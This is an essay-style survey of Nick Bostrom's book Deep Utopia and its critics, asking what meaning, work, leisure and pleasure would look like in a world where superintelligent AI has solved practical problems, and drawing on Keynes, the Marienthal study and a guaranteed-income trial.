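# Meaning and Purpose in a Solved World: Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia and Its Critics

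## Bostrom's 2024 book and the question it asks

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is a book of philosophy about what people would live for if technology had solved their practical problems. Bostrom supposes that humanity safely builds artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people, governs it well and makes good use of the resulting wealth. Machines then do everything useful better than people can, and people can redesign their own bodies and minds. He asks what the point of human existence would be then, and what people would do all day.

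### The author and his earlier book

Most readers knew Bostrom for the opposite question of what happens if AI goes wrong. He comes from Sweden, where he studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI at the University of Gothenburg. He then studied physics and computational neuroscience, and took a doctorate at the London School of Economics. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) recounts that in 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, for people who want to use technology to lengthen human life and improve human biology. In 2003 he published the argument that people may be living in a computer simulation. Two years later he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with a small part of a gift of more than £70 million from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. The institute's researchers had no teaching duties and worked first on human enhancement, then increasingly on threats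 to human survival.

*Superintelligence* (2014) began as one chapter of a planned book on catastrophes. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field. He argued that people might build one before they knew how to control it, and that a machine pursuing a badly chosen goal could destroy humanity along the way. In his best-known illustration, which predates the book, an AI tasked with making paperclips turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl's egg, so that the owl can help them build nests, without first working out how to tame an owl. The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that many prominent AI researchers found his basic views implausible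 or thought them a distraction from nearer concerns.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* came out on 27 March 2024, twenty days before Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute. The timing was probably a coincidence, since he had been working on the book for six years. According to the closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Staff blamed bureaucratic hostility, though Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, also quotes a former member who thought the institute had suffered badly for being uncooperative. In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email in which he had called Black people less intelligent than white people. Oxford suspended him, investigated, and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist. By his account,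 the university also said the email played no part in the closure. He now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded.

### What the question takes for granted

Several of the book's terms come from Bostrom's earlier work. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely or to permanently destroy most of its potential. Humanity could therefore survive for a billion years and still suffer an existential catastrophe, for example by stagnating. The paper also defines technological maturity as the state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. A civilisation at that stage could presumably settle space with self-copying probes, rebuild human biology and create wholly artificial minds.

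In 2012, Bostrom listed reaching technological maturity in a form flawed beyond repair as one kind of failure. Anyone who uses that category needs some idea of what an unflawed form would look like. Bostrom wrote then of astronomical numbers of "extremely long and fulfilling lives". His 2024 book is about whether such lives would be fulfilling.

The "solved world" of the subtitle is Bostrom's hypothetical future in which humanity has overcome the practical problems of technology, scarcity and government. Even then, not everybody could get everything they want. In the podcast interview *The path to utopia* (Greenberg, 2024), Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the longest yacht in the world and cannot both succeed, however rich the world becomes.

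Bostrom does not argue in the book that a solved world is likely. Before anyone could live in one, people would have to solve alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. They would also have to stop one another from using obedient AI for war and oppression, and treat properly any digital minds with moral standing. Bostrom told Greenberg that he sets these problems aside to ask "What then?" He thinks somebody should ask that question, but that most people's effort should go into reaching such a world at all.

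### Means and ends

The problem rests on a distinction between two ways of valuing a thing. To value something instrumentally is to value it as a means, for what it brings about. To give it intrinsic or final value is to want it for itself, even if nothing further comes of it. People go to the dentist purely as a means, while most people listen to music for its own sake. People often value an activity in both ways. A man who grows vegetables gets food from it, and he may also love the gardening.

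In a world that supplies every result without effort, people lose their instrumental reasons for doing things but keep their other reasons. Nobody there has to garden in order to eat, so whether a gardener still has a reason to garden depends on how much of its value lay in the activity itself. People seldom have to find this out in ordinary life. A rough test is whether he would still go out to garden in the rain if the vegetables were going to arrive anyway. Bostrom applies a similar test to many familiar activities, including shopping, exercise and learning. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, reports that much of what people take to be valuable in itself turns out to have a large instrumental part, and loses its appeal without it.

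Bostrom calls the resulting condition "post-instrumental", meaning that people are no longer useful, though they can still matter. In an interview with Wylie for Coda Story, he compared the future to a Disneyland that is so automated it needs no human staff, but would still need children to enjoy it.

Bostrom suggested to Greenberg that practical necessities, from earning the rent to brushing one's teeth, hold a human life together as an exoskeleton holds the soft parts of an insect. If he is right, removing those necessities could also damage things that people value for their own sake, because those things developed within the structure that necessity provided. On an early version of the web page for *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) joked about this worry by asking what a greyhound would do with the mechanical lure if it finally caught it.

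### A week of lectures

Bostrom presents these ideas through a story about a course of lectures, with each chapter named after a day of the week. The lecturer is an older version of Bostrom, whom the real Bostrom called "a somewhat ridiculous character" in Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia*. Students interrupt with objections, and three friends who have gatecrashed the course, Kelvin, Tessius and Firafix, argue about it afterwards at the public baths. The lecturer hands out supplementary papers, including five footnoted pages on whether a machine could write knowledge directly into a brain. A fire alarm goes off, the lights fail, and the auditorium's corporate sponsor keeps changing.

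The lecturer also assigns reading, including two fairly long tales. One consists of letters from Feodor the Fox, who looks for a way to end suffering in the forest with the help of his mentor, a pig. They fail. In the other, a very rich man leaves his fortune to a foundation for the benefit of his space heater, because it had improved his life and the people around him had not. The trustees have to work out how to benefit an object that has no preferences. They give it an AI, and it gradually becomes superintelligent, which raises the question of how far a benefactor may change whoever he is trying to help. Scott Alexander, who summarises both tales in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, understood the point of the heater story but found only the vaguest connection between the fox story and the lectures.

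On Saturday the lecturer at last reaches the meaning of life, and a dean cancels the session before he can give his answer.

All this makes it hard to attribute a settled thesis to Bostrom. The claims in the lectures are made by a faintly absurd character, and the best objections to them may come from a student who is also Bostrom's invention. He told Kirkus Reviews that the form gave him some distance from the ideas and let him attack them from several sides. Bostrom says little in the book about his own views. *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024), a review in The Spectator, quotes him describing them as "complicated and uncertain and pluralistic-leaning". He told Greenberg that the book does not state a thesis and then argue for it, and that he designed it as an experience that would put readers in a position to think for themselves.

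Still, some positions recur through the lectures with enough support that critics can fairly test them, and Bostrom has committed himself to a few in interviews. He told Greenberg that he is ultimately optimistic about life in a post-instrumental world, that he is not trying to sell it, and that living well there might mean giving up some present values. Those remarks are better evidence of his own opinion than any single line in the lectures.

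Reviewers disagreed about whether the experiment was worth it. The reviewer at steve.blog thought Bostrom used more than 500 pages to say what would fit in well under 50, and advised readers to skip the first 118. The Spectator's critic enjoyed every part, especially the one about the heater, but thought the book was four or five books in one volume that didn't fit together. Kirkus Reviews' starred review, *Deep Utopia*, called Bostrom a "marvelously energetic prose stylist", though its reviewer tired of the three friends after three pages. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, found the writing engaging but not concise.

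Alexander liked the odd form but made a more damaging complaint about it, that Bostrom wrote plenty of fiction for the book and apparently set none of it in a deep utopia. Alexander thought fiction was a fair test of the vision. If nobody can write a convincing story about happy and meaningful lives in such a world, that is some evidence against it. After finishing the book, he was not sure he could write one himself. Bostrom has a partial reply. He told Kirkus Reviews that the friends' days of lectures, hot springs and talk could be seen as "a fragment of utopia", a sample of life without work. But the sample is small, and the friends still live in a world with deans, sponsors and power cuts.

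### Why ask now

In the opening pages, Bostrom says his practical reason for writing is that "our civilization looks to be approaching a critical juncture", where people will have to choose what kind of future they want, and he would rather they had thought about it beforehand. He told Greenberg that the book has a "secret purpose", which is to give people something to read first if they ever have to decide, in an AI laboratory, a government or some worldwide assembly, what the future should hold. He hopes it would give them some concepts and put them in a generous and playful frame of mind, since he suspects that their mood when they approach the choice will affect what they choose.

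His theoretical reason would hold even if no such choice were coming. He calls the idea of deep utopia a "philosophical particle accelerator". Physicists smash particles together at very high energies to reveal constituents that are bound together in ordinary matter, and Bostrom wants to separate values in a similar way. Work, for instance, brings income, status, company, skill and the sense of being useful, and a person who loves their job may not know which of these they love. Imagining a world in which work no longer brings income or serves a useful purpose makes it easier to see what the rest is worth.

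Both reasons are open to challenge. Against the practical one, the steve.blog reviewer argues that AI will transform work long before anyone can edit human biology with precision, so most of the book concerns powers that the people facing the choice will not have. That is a fair point against many of the lectures, though less so against the early ones on a world without jobs. The accelerator thought experiment has a different weakness, since its results can be judged only by human intuition. Bostrom told Greenberg that people's goals depend on their current situation, so a very different life can feel like somebody else's. A reader who recoils from utopia may have noticed that it lacks something of real value, or may just be reacting to how unfamiliar it is, and we cannot tell which from the thought experiment alone.

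In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Matthew Hammerton (2024), a philosopher at Singapore Management University, accepted both reasons as excellent but complained that Bostrom never returns to them. He wanted reminders along the way of how particular discussions served either purpose, and found it "especially jarring" that the book has no conventional conclusion to explain the point of what came before and what it achieved. Bostrom's wish to offer an experience explains the missing conclusion but doesn't quite excuse it, because a reader who is content without a thesis may still want to know which elementary values the thought experiment revealed. Hammerton enjoyed the book on the whole, but expected many readers to finish it unconvinced that the problem deserved such extensive attention.

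## How superintelligence makes human work, and then leisure, unnecessary

Bostrom works up to a world in which people have nothing useful left to do. He sorts utopias into five kinds, each of which removes more necessities than the one before. Smith goes through them in order in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a reader's review on The Times of Israel's blog pages.

The first is a utopia of better government and culture. Most older utopias, including feminist and Marxist ones, are of this type. Such a society has got rid of oppression and bad institutions, but its people still have to farm, build and nurse the sick. As Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten, goods are still scarce there and people still die, though the government distributes goods fairly and everyone gets good health care.

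A post-scarcity utopia removes material want. Medieval peasants imagined one in the Land of Cockaigne, where the walls were sausages and the sky rained cheese, as Cuthbertson recounts in *AI and the meaning of life*. Resources are abundant at this stage, but people still have to work to turn them into usable things. Rich countries have largely reached this utopia by the peasant's standard, and Bostrom told Greenberg that a full fridge is no longer a fantasy. The abundance would have limits. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* points out that superintelligence cannot make more land, so housing might absorb much of a fantastically rich economy. Smith reports Bostrom's worry that a population living in luxury could grow until each person's share was small again. Keeping everyone rich might therefore require worldwide limits on population.

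In a post-work utopia, machines do every job more cheaply than a person could. In Bostrom's terms, capital becomes a substitute for labour, since employers can buy machines instead of hiring people. People no longer have to work, but they also cannot earn a living by working, so they need another source of income, and they lose the bargaining power that comes from being able to strike. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) cites a 2025 study from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab indicating that AI was already displacing people from entry-level jobs.

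Smith illustrates the next stage with Bill Gates, who doesn't need to work but still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. In a post-instrumental utopia, machines would keep him clean and fit without any effort from him. The last stage is a plastic utopia, in which people can also change their bodies, minds and surroundings at will.

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy". He contrasts it with "deep redundancy", in which people no longer need to make an effort for any practical end, including their own fitness, learning or enjoyment. According to Hammerton, Bostrom regards the shallow kind as "relatively superficial" and spends most of the book on the deep kind.

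The steps are in logical order, but a society need not go through them in that order. A country with a brutal government and many poor people could skip the first two steps by having machines take over all paid work. Smith complains that Bostrom mostly neglects class relations, and asks who the utopia is for.

### Why Keynes was wrong about the working week

The economist John Maynard Keynes expected rich countries to be close to a post-work condition by now. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), published early in the Great Depression, he argued that the slump was hiding a longer trend. If capital grew by 2% a year, the world would have seven and a half times as much equipment after a century. He also thought technical efficiency was rising by more than 1% a year. He predicted that by 2030 the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times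 as high as in 1930. If there were no important wars or population growth, humanity would have solved its economic problem, or nearly.

Keynes's essay is best known for its fifteen-hour week. He thought "the old Adam" in people would make them want some work to be contented, long after most work had become unnecessary. He therefore proposed sharing out what was left in three-hour shifts, which might put off the problem of leisure "for a great while". People often take the fifteen-hour week instead as his estimate of how much work would still be necessary.

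Keynes dreaded the end of the struggle for subsistence. He argued that evolution had shaped people for that struggle, and that they would lose their traditional purpose if they won it. He expected something like a general nervous breakdown, and thought he could already see it among the wives of well-to-do men, who no longer had to do their traditional tasks but had found nothing more amusing to do.

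Friedman (2015) points out in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* that Keynes was roughly right about economic growth but badly wrong about working hours. According to The Economist, average weekly hours in the rich world have fallen from more than 60 in the late nineteenth century to fewer than 40 today. Bostrom told Greenberg that people work perhaps 25% less than in Keynes's time. People have also taken some leisure in ways that weekly hours don't measure, such as longer schooling, parental leave and longer retirement. But they have taken most of the gains from growth as extra consumption, which Bostrom described as greed triumphing over sloth.

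Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel because they want to be above their neighbours. He accepted that relative needs might be insatiable, but based his forecast on the absolute ones. The economist Fred Hirsch examined relative needs in *Social Limits to Growth* (1977). He used the term "positional goods" for goods that people value partly because others lack them, such as a degree from a famous university or a house in the best street. Economic growth can give everyone a refrigerator but not a house in the best street. Hirsch argued that as people get richer, more of what they want is positional. They spend more time competing for it and its price rises, so getting richer does not bring them any nearer to having enough.

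Bostrom thinks much of the extra consumption went this way. Friedman puts more weight on inequality. Average output grew about as Keynes expected, but the income of the typical family grew much more slowly, so most people never got the choice he imagined. Both explanations can be partly true, but if Friedman is right, the failure of the fifteen-hour week to arrive is weaker evidence that people would refuse leisure in the future if they could afford it.

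Even if people never have enough, as Hirsch's argument suggests, wanting more money gives them a reason to work only if working brings in more money. Bostrom made this point to Greenberg, although according to Scripter, Bostrom's book allows that new desires, ambitious social projects or the endless pursuit of status could keep people working indefinitely. If AI does everything better and more cheaply, a man who wants a longer yacht than his rival's cannot get it by working overtime. So the desire for more, which made Keynes wrong about the twentieth century, would not protect human jobs from superintelligence. People would go on competing for positional goods with whatever income they had from other sources.

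### A culture of leisure

Bostrom's remedy for shallow redundancy is to raise people for leisure. Hammerton quotes him describing a culture that would encourage hobbies and promote spirituality, the arts, sport, nature, games, food and conversation as "playgrounds for our souls". People would develop their virtues and abilities in these activities instead of in jobs. Bostrom told Cuthbertson that this would require a shift towards "enjoyment and appreciation rather than usefulness and efficiency", beginning with completely overhauling the school curriculum. Schools now mostly prepare children for employment, but a child who will never have a job could spend those years learning to enjoy music or keep up a friendship.

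The book supports the idea with historical case studies, which Hammerton found interesting, and he found this part of the argument especially persuasive. The Economist's article on the book mentions several groups who might show how people would live: aristocrats and bohemians enjoy the arts, monks and nuns live in contemplation, athletes devote themselves to sport, and retired people do a bit of everything.

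Keynes reached the opposite conclusion about one of these groups, the rich of his day. He called them an "advance guard" for a life that everyone else would later reach, and judged that most of them had "failed disastrously" to live it well. He thought those who failed were the ones with an independent income but no "associations or duties or ties".

That qualification helps explain why the precedents support different conclusions. Monks and nuns do no ordinary paid work, but they follow a rule that sets out every hour of the day, and they believe their prayers matter. Landed aristocrats had tenants, relatives and a position to keep up, and they depended on other people's labour. Most retired people can look back on decades of work and feel they have earned their rest. Each group has lived without jobs but with some other source of structure or esteem. The precedents are therefore good evidence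 that something other than employment can organise a life, but weaker evidence that hobbies alone can do it or that a whole population could live this way.

### Evidence from an unemployed town and a cash trial

*Marienthal* (1933), one of the best-known studies of life without work, describes a place where it went very badly. Marienthal was an Austrian village near Vienna that depended on a single textile factory, which closed around the start of the Depression. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village in the winter of 1931–32, when it had about 1,500 inhabitants in 478 families. In roughly three-quarters of the families, nobody had a job. The researchers kept a file on each family, asked people to write down what they did hour by hour, examined shop and club records, and timed pedestrians on the main street.

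The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging. Men walked slowly and stopped often, and many could not account for their day on the time sheets. Women had lost factory jobs too, but they still ran their households and walked faster. The researchers classed 69% of families as resigned, 23% as unbroken and 8% as broken.

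The village had lost its income as well as its work, which weakens Marienthal as evidence against a happy life of leisure. Families lived on unemployment relief, which was small and ran out, and the researchers found that mood was worse in families with less money. The families they called unbroken had on average 34 schillings a month per adult or the equivalent in children, while the most apathetic had 19. We cannot tell from Marienthal how much of the apathy came from having nothing to do and how much from being poor and frightened about getting poorer. It does count against the idea that free time produces a leisure culture by itself, because the village had a library, clubs and a lively political life before the closure, and people withdrew from all of them.

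A more recent experiment changed people's income but not their jobs. OpenResearch, a nonprofit partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recruited 3,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. It gave 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years without conditions, and gave the other 2,000 $50 a month for comparison. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that people who got the larger sum were 2 percentage points less likely to be in work than the comparison group, and worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. The researchers found no clear improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs and no significant effect on education overall.

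A companion paper, *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), found that recipients' stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but that these gains had faded by the second. The money also did not make people idle. Because the payments were randomly assigned, these results are much more trustworthy evidence about cash than Marienthal is about idleness. But $12,000 a year is not enough to live on, the recipients knew the payments would stop, and most kept their jobs.

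We can't learn much from either study about a world in which nobody works. In Marienthal people lost their work and their income together, and in the American trial they gained income and mostly kept their work. A proper test would take away everyone's jobs at once, leave them well off, and continue until there were adults who had grown up expecting nothing else. Nobody has run a test like that. The participants in both studies also lived among people who thought a healthy adult ought to have a job, and much of the shame of unemployment may depend on that belief.

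Work provides income, routine, esteem, company, skill and meaning, but it also imposes stress, danger, hierarchy and lost time. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) therefore sensibly argues that we should compare whole societies, and that replacing work creates value only if other institutions provide the benefits work used to provide. Marienthal did not meet that condition, since it lost almost everything work had supplied and gained only a few institutions that handed out relief. Bostrom's leisure culture is a proposal for the missing institutions, but nobody has yet tried it at scale.

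### People caught in the transition

Even if a leisure culture would suit people who grew up in it, it might not suit those who did not. Scripter, a philosopher at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, focuses on the years when AI has taken many jobs but society is still organized around having one. He grants Bostrom's point that in a world where no one has worked for a long time, unemployment may not do the damage it does now, but he is concerned about people who lose their jobs well before that world exists.

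Scripter is replying to a common argument that people can find meaning outside paid work. The philosopher John Danaher, for instance, holds that hobbies and voluntary work can supply the same excellence, community and status as a job, and that paid work as it exists is bad for people in several ways. The economist Daniel Susskind adds that people find meaning in work because they spend most of their lives there, and that in another society they would find it in something else.

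Scripter accepts that the link is contingent and uses this against the argument. If the importance of work depends on circumstances, it must be judged by the circumstances people are actually in. A job is currently a mark of being a respectable member of society and the usual way to get the colleagues, tools and organisation needed to contribute anything substantial. Someone who loses their job loses all of this at once, even if they can still join a choir or a football club.

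Scripter's second reason is that people build up their commitments over years and cannot change the resulting identity just by deciding to. His example is a trucker who thinks of life on the road as part of who he is. If self-driving lorries replace truckers more or less overnight, there may be other worthwhile things he could do, but he may be unable to care about them. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem. The trucker has suffered both a "meaning whack", which is the sudden loss of a source of meaning in someone's life, and a "meaning wipe", which is the loss of a whole kind of source, such as an occupation. Such a sudden loss is hard to adapt to, and its scale also makes it hard to find a replacement. Scripter thinks a basic income would probably be necessary, but that it would replace only the lost wages.

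The argument establishes that some people would lose something that alternatives cannot make up for, but not how many people or for how long. Scripter allows that some people adapt easily and that others form new identities in time. Much would depend on speed, because a trade that disappears in three years displaces people in the middle of their careers, whereas over forty years it would mostly lose recruits. This is partly why Scripter is sympathetic to proposals to slow AI down. As Bostrom's word "superficial" implies, post-work purpose may well be the easier problem philosophically, but it is the one that people now alive are most likely to face.

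Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is less worried about meaning. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argued that it is probably a mistake to think a task becomes meaningless because an AI could do it better. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, and this does not seem to trouble them much. He enjoys swimming, video games and talking to friends, none of which has any economic value, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from human relationships. People who want a sense of achievement could still spend years on a very difficult project. He found it harder to say how people would make a living.

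Some evidence supports him, since people still enjoy games that computers play better than they do. The Economist notes that interest in chess has grown since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and that an industry has grown up around video-game contests, though computers can easily beat the human players.

But Amodei's examples are activities that people already did for their own sake, and he chose them while holding an absorbing job himself. The trucker cared about driving freight, which served a purpose beyond the driving. Amodei offers him other things to do but doesn't explain how he would come to care about them. Scripter mentions that Amodei later warned that AI might automate half or more of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. If he is right, many people will face the accessibility problem well before anybody has built a leisure culture.

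Amodei's reply also does not address deep redundancy. He says that when he tries to cycle up a mountain faster, it doesn't matter to him that someone else is faster still. It might matter if he could become just as fast by taking a pill.

### Jobs that people might keep

Bostrom grants that automation might leave some jobs for humans. According to a review by Calum Chace, Bostrom suggests that customers may sometimes want whoever serves them to be conscious, and that other jobs may require someone with moral status, meaning someone whose interests count for their own sake. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom gives priests, prostitutes and politicians as examples. People might insist on a human in these jobs even if a machine could do everything the human does.

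Chace observes that conscious machines could take even these jobs. That is true where the customer wants somebody who really feels something. It is less clear for the priest, since a congregation that wants a fellow human will not accept a machine just because it has feelings. Demand for humans in such roles would then last as long as people kept that preference, and a generation brought up by machines might not keep it. Bostrom raised a similar doubt about AI companions with Greenberg. He said older people are sure it is better to spend time with real humans, but wondered whether this might only be a hang-up of people his age.

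*What Will Remain for People to Do* argues that some human work would survive even if machines were more productive at every task. Two of its reasons are close to Bostrom's. People may prefer some things to be made or done by a human, and they may want a human to exercise moral judgement in some decisions. The third reason is comparative advantage, the economic principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse than you at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time away from operating. Similarly, if machines are needed for very valuable tasks, it may be worth leaving less valuable ones to people.

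The principle of comparative advantage is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that people can earn a living. The surgeon needs a secretary because there is only one of her. Machines can be copied, and if another one costs less to run than a person costs to feed, the work left for people will pay less than they need to live on. Bostrom told Greenberg that AI would do everything "better and cheaper", and the lower cost is what makes human labour unsaleable. He expects "something approximating full unemployment", which leaves room for the priests and politicians. There would not be enough jobs for everyone else unless very rich people came to want human service on an enormous scale.

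### What effort achieves when machines deliver the result

Suppose people do get a good leisure culture. They paint, garden, study, train and bring up children, and nobody thinks less of them for not having a job. Bostrom's deeper problem is that a machine could also supply whatever practical results they get from these activities.

Most people who go to the gym want to be healthier, stronger or better-looking. Bostrom imagines microscopic robots that condition the body during sleep, which would leave someone who runs for the sake of her heart with no reason to run. Someone who runs to improve her mood would have no reason either, if technology could produce the mood directly. A person who enjoys the running itself would still have her reason. The most awkward case is the runner who wants to improve. She could have a faster body by morning, so if she trained for months instead, she must care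 about having become faster by training. Plenty of amateur runners do seem to care about that, and they already consider doping cheating even when they aren't competing.

Today, a person who wants to speak Portuguese has to study it. Bostrom told Bi that to add the language directly to someone's brain, a machine would have to read the trillions of connections between brain cells and work out what they encode. It would then have to calculate which connections to change without damaging other knowledge or altering the person's character too much, and physically make those changes. He thinks this is a task for mature superintelligence. Until then, reading, thinking and talking remain the best ways to change what is in one's head.

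Learning should therefore outlast many kinds of paid work. Bi noted that an AI might soon write a better interview than his, but he would still have to read Bostrom's book to understand it. Bostrom said he had believed since his late teens that philosophy had a deadline, because AIs or enhanced humans would eventually do it much better, so he decided to work on questions where it might matter to have the answer now rather than in a few hundred years.

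Once brain editing works, study no longer has any advantage as a way of acquiring knowledge. Installing knowledge a little at a time, with pauses, could be as safe as learning it slowly, because people would still have time to notice how the new ideas were changing them and to stop. Study would still offer the experience of working something out, which some people love and others tolerate only to pass an exam.

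Shopping is a pastime for many people as well as a chore. The shopper looks for things she will like, compares them and sometimes discovers a taste she didn't know she had. An AI that understood her tastes better than she does could choose more accurately, and have a coat delivered before she realised she needed one. Chace lists browsing and collecting antiques among the pleasures that would come to feel pointless. A collector enjoys the hunt partly because he might miss something if he doesn't look. If his AI can locate every Georgian writing desk in the country in a second, he no longer has that reason to go round the shops.

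Shopping keeps some of its point when the choice itself matters, or when two friends spend an afternoon in town mainly for each other's company. A man who wants his home to express his own judgement cannot get that from a room a machine furnished perfectly, because the room expresses the machine's judgement. Cuthbertson lists a child's drawing for its parents and a handmade gift for a loved one among the few things an AI cannot improve on. Bostrom uses the term "sociocultural entanglement" for ties of this kind, which require a particular person to do something, so a better product from somewhere else would not be a substitute.

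Readers resist Bostrom's argument most when he applies it to raising children. He argues that a superintelligent AI could build a perfect substitute for a parent, one that would never be tired or short-tempered and would know more about child development than anyone alive. At that stage, he writes, you might be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". The remark is comic, but it follows the same reasoning as the gym example. If what matters is how the child turns out, and a machine gets better results, then the parent's effort makes things worse.

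In his interview with Bi, Bostrom called relationships one of the more plausible places for purpose to survive. If a robot replaced a parent so perfectly that nobody, including the child, ever noticed, you might still think something bad had happened, because a different person would be playing the part and the child's beliefs about who loves it would be false. If you value the connection between that particular parent and child, no substitute can provide it.

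This is a good reply, but it doesn't entirely remove the worry about harm. The parent now has a reason to be involved that doesn't depend on being the most competent carer available, but the child still has an interest in competent care. The value of having one's real mother or father around could easily outweigh a slight difference in competence, but if the machine is far better, a parent who insists on doing everything may be serving their own need for purpose at the child's expense. The obvious compromise is to let the machine handle nappies and dental care while the parent still reads the bedtime story. However, people also come to love a child by looking after it, and nobody knows how much care a parent could hand over before the relationship weakened.

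Chace points out that even if parenting kept all its value, raising each child takes about twenty years, and people in Bostrom's solved world would live far longer than people do now. A parent whose children had grown up could have centuries left to fill.

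## Pleasure and experience when minds can be redesigned

At technological maturity, a parent with centuries left to live could have the feeling of emptiness removed. This is an example of plasticity, which defines the last of Bostrom's five utopias. On the book's web page, Bostrom writes that human nature would become "fully malleable". People could raise their usual mood, give themselves the motivation to practise the cello every morning, or remove their capacity for boredom. They could also delete a memory or acquire a skill overnight.

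Plasticity makes the problem of purpose worse, because it takes away even the work people do on themselves. In a plastic utopia, a machine could quickly give a bad-tempered man the patience he might otherwise spend years learning. But plasticity is also part of the answer. If a life without useful work is bad only because it feels empty, an engineer can change the feeling directly. As Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten, this limits how badly things could go, since people who found nothing else to do could still live in perfect bliss.

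The Bayesian Investor blog's review of the book quotes an example of how such a redesign might work. People born unable to feel pain often have health problems because nothing warns them of an injury. Their surroundings could be made safer, but Bostrom offers a more ambitious remedy, an "exoskin" of sensors too thin to see or feel. If the wearer touched a hot plate, the exoskin would contract the muscles and pull the hand away without causing pain. Boredom is also useful because it drives people to look for something new, so anyone who removed it would have to decide what should prompt them to do that instead.

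Even in a plastic world, positional goods would be scarce, and nobody could fully control other people without being a despot. Bostrom discusses both limits, but in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) thinks Bostrom underrates them. Schwitzgebel assumes only that some advanced beings will reproduce faster than others and that their descendants will inherit whatever made them faster. The fastest lineages then grow exponentially while the energy and matter within reach stay finite, so anyone who wanted to turn a mountain into candy would have to compete for it with many other superintelligences.

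People in such a world would have plenty left to strive for, though Schwitzgebel doesn't predict that the competition would be hostile, since evolution also rewards cooperation. He guesses that a future without competition would be unstable, because a single fast-growing lineage could restart it. Bostrom supposes a well-governed world, whose government would have to prevent this indefinitely. If it failed, people who had edited themselves into contentment might lose out to more restless rivals.

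### The five-ringed defence

Bostrom responds to the loss of purpose with what he calls a five-ringed defence. Each ring is a kind of value that people could still have in a plastic utopia:

1. Hedonic valence, which is how good or bad an experience feels.
2. Experience texture, which is what an experience contains besides pleasure, such as the perception of beauty or the understanding of a truth.
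3. Autotelic activity, which people do for its own sake.
4. Artificial purpose, which comes from goals that people adopt or arrange so that they have something to strive for.
5. Sociocultural entanglement, the ties and traditions that call for a particular person to act.

Pleasure and experience texture don't require anyone to do anything. A reader who thinks a life of rich and happy experience is already good can treat other sources of value as extras.

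### Pleasure without the addict's life

Bostrom told Greenberg that pleasure is intellectually trite but may be the single most important thing in a good future. He thinks people dismiss it too quickly. Wireheading, or producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain, makes them think of a junkie on a flea-infested mattress in a dark room.

Much of what is wrong with a junkie's life comes from the drug's side effects. He gets ill, neglects his children, and needs larger doses to feel the same. Eventually he may crave a drug he hardly enjoys. Bostrom has in mind a lasting pleasure with none of these effects, in a world where one person's pleasure would not leave anyone else hungry. Someone who still objects must be objecting to a life of pleasure as such, and that objection is harder to justify.

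Alexander describes a more attractive version, in which a person could walk through the woods at sunrise with the joy they felt when their first child was born, then walk somewhere else in the afternoon with a different mix of blissful feelings. Bostrom writes of such a feeling that "if the sensation were translated into tears of gratitude, rivers would overflow".

The philosopher David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, wants to abolish suffering. Alexander recognised him as one of the unnamed characters at the fictional lectures. In the abstract of a talk on his website, HedWeb, Pearce proposes using genome editing and AI to replace pain and suffering in all species with "information-sensitive gradients of bliss". Moods would still rise and fall with events, but they would never drop below hedonic zero, the point where an experience feels neither good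 nor bad.

The gradients are Pearce's answer to a practical objection. Someone who always felt perfect would have no reason to phone a friend or take her hand off a hot stove. If her mood fell from wonderful to pleasant, she would still know that something was wrong. Nobody has yet built a mind like this, and we don't know whether such a mild signal would prompt people to act as reliably as pain does.

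Bostrom has some sympathy with the programme. In a footnote that the Bayesian Investor blog quotes, he imagines an advanced civilisation that arrives on Earth and insists on preserving its psychopathic killers and death squads for the sake of natural diversity. He thinks this would be callous, and he means the comparison for people who want to keep nature unchanged, including its predators. He also told Greenberg that getting rid of the bad things in human and animal life might be reason enough to want a solved world, even without any new pleasures.

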